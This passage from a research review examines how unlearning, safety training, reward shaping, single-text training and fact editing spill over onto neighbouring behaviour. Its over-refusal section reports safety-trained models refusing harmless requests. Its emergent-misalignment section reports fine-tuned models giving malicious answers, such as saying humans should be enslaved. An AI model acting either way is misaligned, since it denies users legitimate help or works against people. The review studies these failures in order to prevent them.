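| Original model, before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Linked people | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Same question form | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Retain data chosen by topic barely helped, even for questions on the same topic. Same-form data gave the best average in all three groups, although the model still lost about half of its original score. But with gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set, questions about linked people protected the two topical groups better than same-form questions did.

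In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), retain data about related subjects preserved neighboring facts slightly better than general Wikipedia text did. Scores on those facts were 0.584 versus 0.564 with one method and 0.616 versus 0.603 with another. The experiment did not include a same-form retain set, so it doesn't contradict Chang and Lee.

RippleBench can't show whether similarity in topic or in the kind of fact requested matters more, because it sorts questions only by topic. Its questions are also all multiple-choice, like those in WMDP-Bio, so some of the damage on distant topics could come from that shared format. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) lists questions of the same form as a third kind of neighbor to test, alongside people directly linked to the target and people with a looser connection, such as other historians of the same period. A developer who removes facts about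 one historian would then test the model on the birth dates of unrelated politicians as well as on facts about the historian's colleagues.

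## Whether shared representations cause the damage

Unlearning does the most damage to topics close to the target, but these topics overlap with the target in their text as well as in the model's representations. Articles on biology and medicine, for example, use many of the same words and sentence forms, and medical articles contain some biology. Missing training text can also make a model worse at a neighboring topic without any unlearning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and it predicted text about medicine, chemistry and earth science less well than a model trained on all the articles. A correlation between closeness and damage therefore doesn't show that shared representations cause the damage.

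The direction of the correlation can depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly a model connected each fact to others. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, those facts were less likely than others to survive, though the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25 on average). After a different method, they were still more likely to survive.

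To test whether overlap causes the damage, researchers have to change the overlap while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. Madl did this for single words by editing their output rows. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did it for a whole subject by using a training method that gives the subject its own part of the network.

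### Giving biology its own weights

In ordinary training, any example can update any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method that blocks parts of the gradient, so that a developer can choose which weights learn from which data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", updates in most layers could pass through only one entry of the hidden state. Of all the output rows, the one for "California" aligned most closely with that entry after training. The rows for other spellings of the name came next, along with those for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although they had not routed any of these tokens.

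Absorption occurs when the model also uses a feature learned from the routed examples for related examples. Those related examples then produce less error, so training is less likely to build the same feature elsewhere.

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They then treated three groups of Wikipedia articles differently.

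| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | all | only the reserved ones |
| A random 10% of other articles | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | all | all |

The second group trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, a developer can remove much of the model's biology knowledge by setting those weights to zero. At any given level of performance on other topics, this removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of the training data. The removal was also harder to reverse than with RMU, since restoring the model's performance on biology took 350 steps of further training instead of 50. The method needed roughly 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

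### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to control overlap and never deleted the reserved weights. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on the same Wikipedia text, about 3.7 percent of which was biology. The models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps and ordinary training for the rest.

To measure separation, the researchers averaged each test article's final-layer hidden states and scaled the result to length 1. Each subject's articles form a cloud of points, and the researchers compared these clouds using three metrics. One compares the spread within the clouds to the distance between them, and the other two measure how much the two distributions differ. Biology moved further from the other subjects on all three metrics as the share of SGTM steps grew. The biggest change came between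 40 and 60 percent, which divided the models into a more entangled group and a more separated one.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes biology text less likely, focusing on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their old values. RMU redirects the hidden states for the forget set.

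For each method, the researchers tried four to six settings and repeated each one five times. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this means the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average. The table compares how much the loss on other text had risen by that point in the model without SGTM and in the most separated models.

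| Method | Cost ratio, unrelated topics | Cost ratio, adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 | about 4 |
| WDR | about 1.3, with overlapping error ranges | above 1, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |

The adjacent topics were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They are a harder test because they are closest to biology and the retain set didn't include them. Under WGA, separation helped adjacent topics as much as unrelated ones. RMU did so little damage that the researchers could not tell whether the models differed on adjacent topics.

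WDR may have benefited least from having a separate place for biology because its training objective doesn't use the biology text. It changes the weights generally and relies on the retain set to repair the damage.

### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. SGTM changes how the model learns, which may alter other properties too. Their design does rule out differences in the data or the unlearning method as explanations. Earlier studies had varied those while leaving the model unchanged.

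The most obvious alternative explanation is where the model stores its biology knowledge. SGTM separates the hidden states, but it also places that knowledge in a small set of reserved weights. Unlearning might do less damage because it can make most of its changes in those weights. Measuring how much each method changed the reserved weights would help separate the two explanations.

The models also differed in how well they predicted biology before unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues measured changes from each model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may be easier to reach from some starting points than others. They trained only one model at each level and repeated only the unlearning, so chance differences between training runs could explain why the 20 percent model did as well as the separated group under RMU.

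Even so, the experiment is much better evidence of a cause than RippleBench's distance curves. Separating one subject from the rest reduced the damage from removing it, and the WGA results split into the same two groups as the separation measurements.

### A lower bound on damage in image models

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) asked how much damage is unavoidable in a model whose representations already overlap. They studied diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt.

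For each concept, such as "dog", they consider all prompts that produce an image of it. Each prompt gives an activation vector at a chosen layer and step, and together these vectors form the concept's region *R*. They then extend every region by a fixed radius. The entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}(R_{\text{target}} \cap R_{\text{others}})}{\text{vol}(R_{\text{target}})}$$

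A value of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means that other concepts cover the whole region. Volumes are impractical to calculate in so many dimensions, so the researchers used 50 prompts per concept and counted how many of the target's vectors lay close to a vector from a neighboring concept.

Their theorem sets a minimum for γ, the average distance by which unlearning moves the activations of all other concepts:

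$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after unlearning. *L* limits how much the probability of producing a concept can change when an activation moves by one unit.

The proof first shows that if a prompt always produced a dog before the edit and now does so with probability at most ε, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. It then shows that the activations of other concepts' prompts in the overlap must move just as far. Wang and colleagues estimated *L* at 0.174 in the original model. With ε = 0.05, the target's activations must move by at least 5.5 units. Activations for other concepts must then move by an average of at least 4.9 units if κ is 0.89, and 1.5 if it is 0.27.

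### Damage to neighboring concepts

The researchers tested 13 unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, mainly with five targets. On average across the targets, no method both removed the target from more than 90 percent of images generated from prompts for it and preserved more than 80 percent of the model's accuracy on neighbors. STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods, removed the target from 99.8 percent of those images but preserved only 18 percent of the accuracy on neighbors, compared with 71 percent on unrelated concepts. The table shows STEREO's results for each target.

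| Target | κ | Neighbors | Neighbor accuracy preserved | Average movement of neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32% | 76 |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 28% | 234 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 15% | 233 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 14% | 241 |
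| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 2% | 257 |

Across the five targets, accuracy on neighbors falls steadily as κ rises. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching this ranking, but four of the five targets are animals with similar values of κ.

A bigger problem is that the list of neighbors includes examples of the target. Puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers are all dogs, so a model that can no longer draw dogs should fail on all of them. Mares, stallions, foals and ponies are all horses. The experiment's classifier has separate labels for "labrador" and "dog", so these failures count as damage. Castle, which has the lowest overlap, mostly has neighbors that are other kinds of building. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how many of a target's neighbors are examples of it. Better evidence of spillover would be the losses for donkeys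 and zebras, which are not horses.

Wang and colleagues added five targets to fill the gap between castle and the animals: snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83. Averaged over four methods, accuracy on neighbors again fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. The correlations for the individual methods were not statistically significant. The researchers also tested three targets with one method in a newer model, SDXL. Preservation again fell as entanglement rose, from 91 percent for the least entangled target to 77 percent for the most entangled.

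### The assumptions behind the bound

Among other things, the theorem assumes that *L* exists and also applies to the change from the original model to the edited one. The researchers estimated *L* by changing the prompt in the original model, so their measurements don't cover the comparison that the proof uses.

The proof also assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap. But κ is a share of the target's region, and the theorem averages over every other concept. The main experiments used 65 concepts, and the researchers found only five close neighbors for "dog". If only those five overlap with it, at most 5 of the 64 other concepts, or about 8 percent of the prompts, can fall in the overlap, even though κ is 0.89. The bound is more plausible for close neighbors than for all other concepts.

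Finally, the proof assumes that an edit moves activations in the overlap as far as it moves the target's other activations. This is probably true if the edit treats similar activations alike, but it may not be if the edit can use other information, such as the word "donkey" in the prompt. An activation can also move without spoiling the image of a donkey.

Wang and colleagues calculated κ in a middle layer but measured movement in a later one, so the nearly proportional rise of movement with κ in the table is weaker support for the theorem than it appears. In the later layer, κ was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, yet the cat's neighbors moved three times as far. The value for castle also fell from 0.77 at step 10 to 0.20 at step 40. The researchers therefore rely on the ranking of κ rather than its exact value.

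### Whether the bound carries over to language models

The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues is compatible with the theorem by Wang and colleagues, because the experiment reduced the damage from unlearning by reducing overlap, while the theorem concerns the damage that remains when overlap is fixed. Little in the proof is specific to images. A similar argument for a language model could replace image activations with hidden states, and the probability of drawing a dog with the probability of revealing a fact. But Wang and colleagues tested their assumptions only on image models.

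The assumption about the overlap is again the most doubtful. *SCOPE* (2026) proves that a fixed linear edit, which removes the same directions from every input, must harm retained classes that use those directions. An edit whose strength depends on the input can do less harm, depending on how well it separates the inputs it should change from those it shouldn't. Similarly, editing a fact at Marco Reus's name affects other facts about him, while editing it later in the sentence doesn't have to.

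The Wikipedia experiment also suggests that overlap alone is a poor predictor of the size of the damage. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to unrelated topics as WDR did in the same models. Other researchers have reduced damage by changing only the method. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), a second stage of training restores performance on the retained examples most strongly correlated with the forget set. The method worked better than earlier ones on image tasks and on safety tests for language models. If some damage is unavoidable in language models, the earlier methods probably caused much more than the minimum.

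The clearest theory for unlearning by gradients covers much simpler models. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyzed linear regression, where each example has a fixed feature vector. They used gradient ascent to remove one example, *x<sub>f</sub>*, and compared the result with a model retrained without it. This comparison removes the effect of missing training data, which complicates most other tests. For another example, *x<sub>q</sub>*, the extra squared error is

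$$\text{extra error}(x_q) \approx c\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

The constant *c* is the same for every *x<sub>q</sub>*. The inner product is this model's kernel, and it is squared because the error is squared. For vectors of length 1, the damage to an example with a cosine of 0.8 is therefore 16 times the damage to one with a cosine of 0.2. Overlap does cause the damage here, because in a linear model an edit to one example can affect another only through their overlap.

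Dolgova and Stich also studied a method that gives the forgotten examples random labels. In their simplified setting, further training on all the retained data restored correct predictions for those data but not for new examples that overlap with the forgotten ones. A developer who tests only on the retained data could miss this damage.

These results don't establish a bound for language models, whose features change during training. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) comes closer with a formula for how changes on the forget set transfer to retained outputs. The formula is exact for linear regression but only a local approximation for nonlinear models.

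In experiments with image classifiers, Dolgova and Stich found the same concentration of damage near the forget set. They used gradient ascent to make a network that recognizes 100 kinds of objects forget half of its training images of couches. Its overall test accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points below that of a retrained network, but its accuracy on new images of couches was 31 percent, compared with 50 percent for the retrained network.

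Their analysis suggests that the damage also depends on what the network learns to predict for the forgotten images, so they used a small second network to supply those predictions. After retraining, the main network recognized 47 percent of the forgotten couches. It recognized 53 percent when the second network had learned from the most similar retained images, but only 20 percent when the second network had learned from random ones. For new images of couches, it recognized 43 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to variation between runs.

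## When a trained habit or refusal spreads beyond its target

Developers usually want a model to refuse or use a figure of speech in some contexts and not in others, but training often extends these habits too far. Safety-trained models have refused harmless requests, and OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Models that learned one odd statement about a color repeated that color in answers about sand and skin, and models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to everyday questions. Researchers have measured overlap inside the model for the refusals and the malicious answers, but not for the goblins or the colors.

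### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also contains 200 similar but unsafe questions for contrast, such as how to kill a person. The researchers classified the answers of several models by hand.

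| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully or partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 99.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to explain this "whether in a video game or in real life".

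Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that certain words trigger a refusal even when the context makes them safe. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training. They inferred this from the answers, since they had no access to the training data and measured nothing inside the models. The Call of Duty answer does not fit this explanation neatly, because it mentions the game, so the safe context affected the answer but did not prevent the refusal.

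### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause inside three newer models, which they fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they tracked the total probability of a list of refusal phrases for three prompts. One was harmful, one asked how to "eliminate jobs at my company", and one asked what happens when a hurricane forms. The probability of a refusal reached about 10 percent even for the hurricane question in the early and middle stages of training.

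They explain this spread by the kernel measurements described earlier. Those measurements covered only 25 prompts of each kind and give the kernel's overall size, without its sign or the entries for refusal words. The measurements therefore show that training on one kind of prompt can strongly affect the other, but not that the effect must be a refusal.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. They used the 250 safe questions from XSTest and 500 harmful requests. Training pulled the hidden states of prompts in the same group together and pushed the two groups apart, with the strongest push for the pairs hardest to separate. They applied this training to a middle layer (13 in the Qwen models and 15 in Llama 3 8B) and froze the later layers.

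The new stage substantially reduced the kernel between harmful prompts and their look-alikes, and changed it much less for other pairs. The next table shows how often the models answered harmless look-alikes, averaged over four benchmarks not used in training. For the third column, the researchers skipped the new stage and instead added the XSTest questions, with suitable answers, to ordinary safety training.

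| Model | Safety training only | XSTest questions added | Contrastive stage first | Safe responses to harmful requests, without and with the contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 78% | 88% | 72%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 78% | 88% | 95%, 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 82% | 92% | 93%, 91% |

Adding the questions as ordinary examples helped only one of the three models, while using them to separate hidden states helped all three. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap matters, but the contrastive stage also used 500 extra harmful requests and labels showing which group each prompt belonged to. A fairer comparison would teach the model the same labels without pushing the hidden states apart. The proof that separation limits the kernel may not apply here, because it assumes that the later layers stay frozen, and Lu and colleagues don't mention freezing them during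 the safety training itself.

The method made Llama 3 8B less accurate on all five general tests, with the largest drop on OpenBookQA, from 45 to 39 percent. A judge model chose its answers over those of the normally trained version 46 percent of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, an older method that adjusts refusal directions in the hidden states achieved the same average compliance and almost the same safety, but the judge chose its answers only 36 percent of the time.

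All these compliance rates come from a filter that searches for typical refusal phrases. Röttger and colleagues had tried a similar filter, which misclassified a GPT-4 answer as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. Such a filter also can't distinguish a partial refusal from a full one.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company investigated again when GPT-5.4 used the words even more. It found that the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response in that personality as in other responses.

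OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problem. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. But as the two words became more common with that prompt, they became more common without it by nearly the same relative proportion.

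Strongly overlapping hidden states would produce this pattern. For a rare word, the same relative increase in probability means the same rise in its logit. If only the output matrix changed, and the hidden states with and without the prompt overlapped almost completely, the logit would rise equally in both cases. But OpenAI counted words and reported no measurements of logits, hidden states or output vectors, so geometry is at most one possible contributor.

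OpenAI emphasizes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contained the words, some of the model's outputs became data for supervised fine-tuning, and training on that data made the words even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Reusing outputs this way can spread a habit without any overlap, because the new training data can place the word directly in other contexts. But it can't explain the parallel growth if that growth happened within a single run of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it did.

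The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. "Troll" and "ogre" may well have output vectors close to that of "goblin", so they could have risen with it, as the neighbors of "seven" did in Madl's experiment. But OpenAI says it rewarded creature metaphors in general, so the reward may have favored each of these words directly. One could test these explanations by comparing each word's growth with its similarity to "goblin" and with the reward it received.

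GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

### One new text that changes other answers

A habit can also start from a single text. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) introduces Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, each a color, place, job or food. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to fantastical stories and scrambled words.

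They trained a model on one text at a time, placing it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how much more likely the keyword becomes on other prompts *x′* with the same theme:

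$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid x')}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid x')}\right]$$

A score of 100 means the keyword became 100 times as likely on average. Since the score is a ratio, it can be high even if the keyword remains rare, but the researchers confirmed that the models also wrote the keywords more often. Priming was much weaker on prompts with a different theme, such as questions about countries after a text about a color. That would make sense if prompts about colors have similar hidden states, but the researchers didn't measure them.

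Priming could be predicted before training. The probability that the model gave the keyword at its place in the text was the best predictor of eight measurements, which included the text's length and the model's overall error on it. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which share the same test prompts, so it doesn't just reflect that some keywords are rarer than others. Three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches, were enough to produce the pattern.

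One explanation is that a surprising keyword requires a larger change. To make the keyword nearly certain, training must raise its probability about 100,000-fold if it starts at 0.00001, but only tenfold if it starts at 0.1. Suppose 30 percent of the increase in log probability carries over to other color prompts. The keyword would then become about 32 times as likely on those prompts in the first case and twice as likely in the second.

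This explanation fits PaLM 2, in which priming increased along with memorization of the text over the first five training steps. In Gemma and Llama, the two were not linked in this way, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism. In those models, the share that carries over may differ from text to text, which could be tested by measuring the kernel between each text and the test prompts.

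### Two ways to reduce priming

If a low starting probability causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce it. Sun and colleagues took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword and had Gemini rewrite them to put a hint before the keyword. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a claim that they are "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". The models still learned the original texts, but the median priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama. Plain rewrites and added texts about the claim's consequences reduced priming less.

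This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changed the predictor while keeping the claim the same. But the rewriting also changed the context in which the model learned the keyword. The hidden state after the hint may overlap less with the hidden state for "The color of sand is", which would reduce priming for a different reason.

The second remedy changes the weights. At the end of training, the researchers undid the largest 8 percent of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96 percent. The model still retained the text, and its predictions on Wikipedia did not get worse. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama.

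Sun and colleagues discovered this by accident. Keeping only the largest 15 percent of the changes had preserved both memorization and priming, so those changes are enough to store a text but aren't necessary for it. They seem to cause most of the priming, and the researchers don't know why. Perhaps the weights that change most also affect the most other prompts, which researchers could check directly.

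### From insecure code to malicious answers

A trained habit can spread between topics that have almost nothing in common. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as claims that humans should be enslaved. The researchers first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025.

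*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original results. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. So the code itself can't have been the cause, and a list of topics close to computer security wouldn't have predicted the damage.

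Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance, as reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state down into a few active features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning and tested them by adding their directions to the hidden states or subtracting them.

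The feature with the strongest effect is the "toxic persona", named for the quotes from morally questionable characters that activate it. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The tokens whose output rows align best with this direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still showed no misalignment in the tests.

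Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad advice in the fine-tuning examples, which lowers the training error, but that character also behaves badly on every other subject. Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment, even though a single score per answer carries much less information than a written example. They take this to suggest that the broad behavior is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

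In a later study of four open-weight models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features and raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent by strengthening a single feature. Fine-tuning on misaligned data had also weakened features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some weakened features made misaligned models behave well again, so the shift involves more than one direction.

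### Removing the shared directions during training

Nadaf tested the explanation most directly, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the resulting hidden states gave four directions for each of four domains, including code and sports. Directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

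| Change to the hidden states | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful data, no change | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

These results show that the directions can produce broad misalignment and that removing them can prevent it. But removing them also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow behavior without the broad one. The random directions may also have carried less of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for this. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment.

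Gradient overlap was a much poorer predictor. Nadaf calculated how strongly the first training step on various data would favor misaligned answers over aligned ones. Insecure code favored misaligned answers about 7 percent more than the same code with an educational framing, but ordinary chat data favored them more than either. Full training also did not reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version.

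### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and behave well otherwise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the broad solution, in which the model also behaves badly elsewhere, much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. On the larger question sets, when one run learned the advice better than another, its alignment score was never more than about 4 points out of 100 higher. They varied only the schedule, so a different training objective might still find a narrower solution.

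Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning moved the hidden states of training prompts and unrelated test prompts. Both moved in similar directions, and the movements were more alike when the hidden states had overlapped more before training. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in how well the training prompts' movement accounted for the test prompts' movement, while overlap with random directions explained about 3 percent. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 percent. These correlations link emergent misalignment to the same kind of closeness that matters for single facts, but they don't show that closeness causes it.

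Other results suggest that the spread also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread further across domains when the model had been good at the task before the harmful training. One possible reason is that a model uses the same internal steps for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing them in one domain changes them in all.

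The cause is still in dispute, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment and reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick recovery in GPT-4o, where 35 training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, also in 35 steps, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

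## Ways to keep a correction narrow, and what they cost

A developer can try to keep a correction narrow by restricting the weight change, training on the target's neighbors as well as the target, training on single tokens, or leaving the weights unchanged. Gradient masking, which gives a topic its own weights, also reduces damage, but the developer has to choose the topic before the model's main training.

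### Restricting the weight change

Madl removed one word's inflated probability by making its output row perpendicular to its neighbors. *AlphaEdit* (2024) applies a similar idea to the matrix *W* that stores facts. It collects the keys of a sample of preserved facts in a matrix *K*<sub>0</sub> and builds a projector *P*, which removes the part of any vector that lies along the directions those keys use. The edit then has the form Δ*P* instead of Δ. Since *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0, the outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly the same. Among these changes, AlphaEdit picks the one that minimizes

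$$\lVert \Delta P K - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

As in MEMIT, *K* holds the new facts' keys and *R* holds their value changes. The second term protects earlier edits, whose keys are in *K<sub>p</sub>*. The third term keeps the weight change small.

Suppose the preserved keys all point along (1, 0) and the edited fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). The projector reduces this key to (0, 0.8), so the weight change must be 1.25 times as large to produce the same new value. For the key (0.99, 0.14), it must be about seven times as large. The key (1, 0) projects to zero, so the edit is impossible. Two facts about the same subject share a key in these editors, so adding a footballer's birthplace to the preserved facts would block an edit to his citizenship.

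The more directions the preserved facts use, the fewer remain for an edit. Keys from a large text sample normally vary at least slightly in every direction, so no direction is completely free. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if the keys vary less along it than a chosen cutoff. A low cutoff rules out directions that the edit needs, but raising it makes the edit more likely to change the preserved facts.

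Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's default cutoff is so high that the projector does almost nothing. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, only a few dozen directions counted as occupied. Switching the projector off barely changed edit success, generalization or specificity across most of the λ range they tried, while raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all three. Lowering the cutoff improved specificity but sharply reduced edit success and generalization. AlphaEdit therefore seems to preserve facts mainly by keeping the weight change small. Sun and colleagues' remedy also limits the size of the change, by undoing the largest weight changes.

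FisherEdit drops the projector and penalizes changes more heavily for weights that strongly affect the model's predictions. It estimates each weight's effect from squared gradients on 1,000 MMLU questions. In Llama 3, its specificity on CounterFact was 75.7 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for AlphaEdit, but the gain was less than one point in Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3. Generalization improved more in those two models, by 6.9 and 3.7 points.

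### How AlphaEdit holds up over many edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original CounterFact tests with 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

| Model | Specificity, unedited | Specificity, 2,000 edits | Edit success, 2,000 edits | Edit success, 5,000 edits | Edit success, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 83% | 76% | 99.8% | 48% | 98% |
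| GPT-2 XL | 78% | 66% | 99.5% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 69% | 99.3% | 49% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 66% | 97.5% | 48% | 48% |

The scores at 2,000 edits match the original paper's for the three models it covered, but specificity had already dropped by 7 to 21 points because the guarantee covers only the sampled keys. Edit success measures only which of two answers is more likely, and at 5,000 edits it is no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real, and its cause is unclear. AlphaEdit also had almost no effect on Phi-3, and edit success in Gemma 2 reached only 45 percent.

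Long runs of edits also harmed other abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on the refusal test XSTest dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although all the edits concerned facts.

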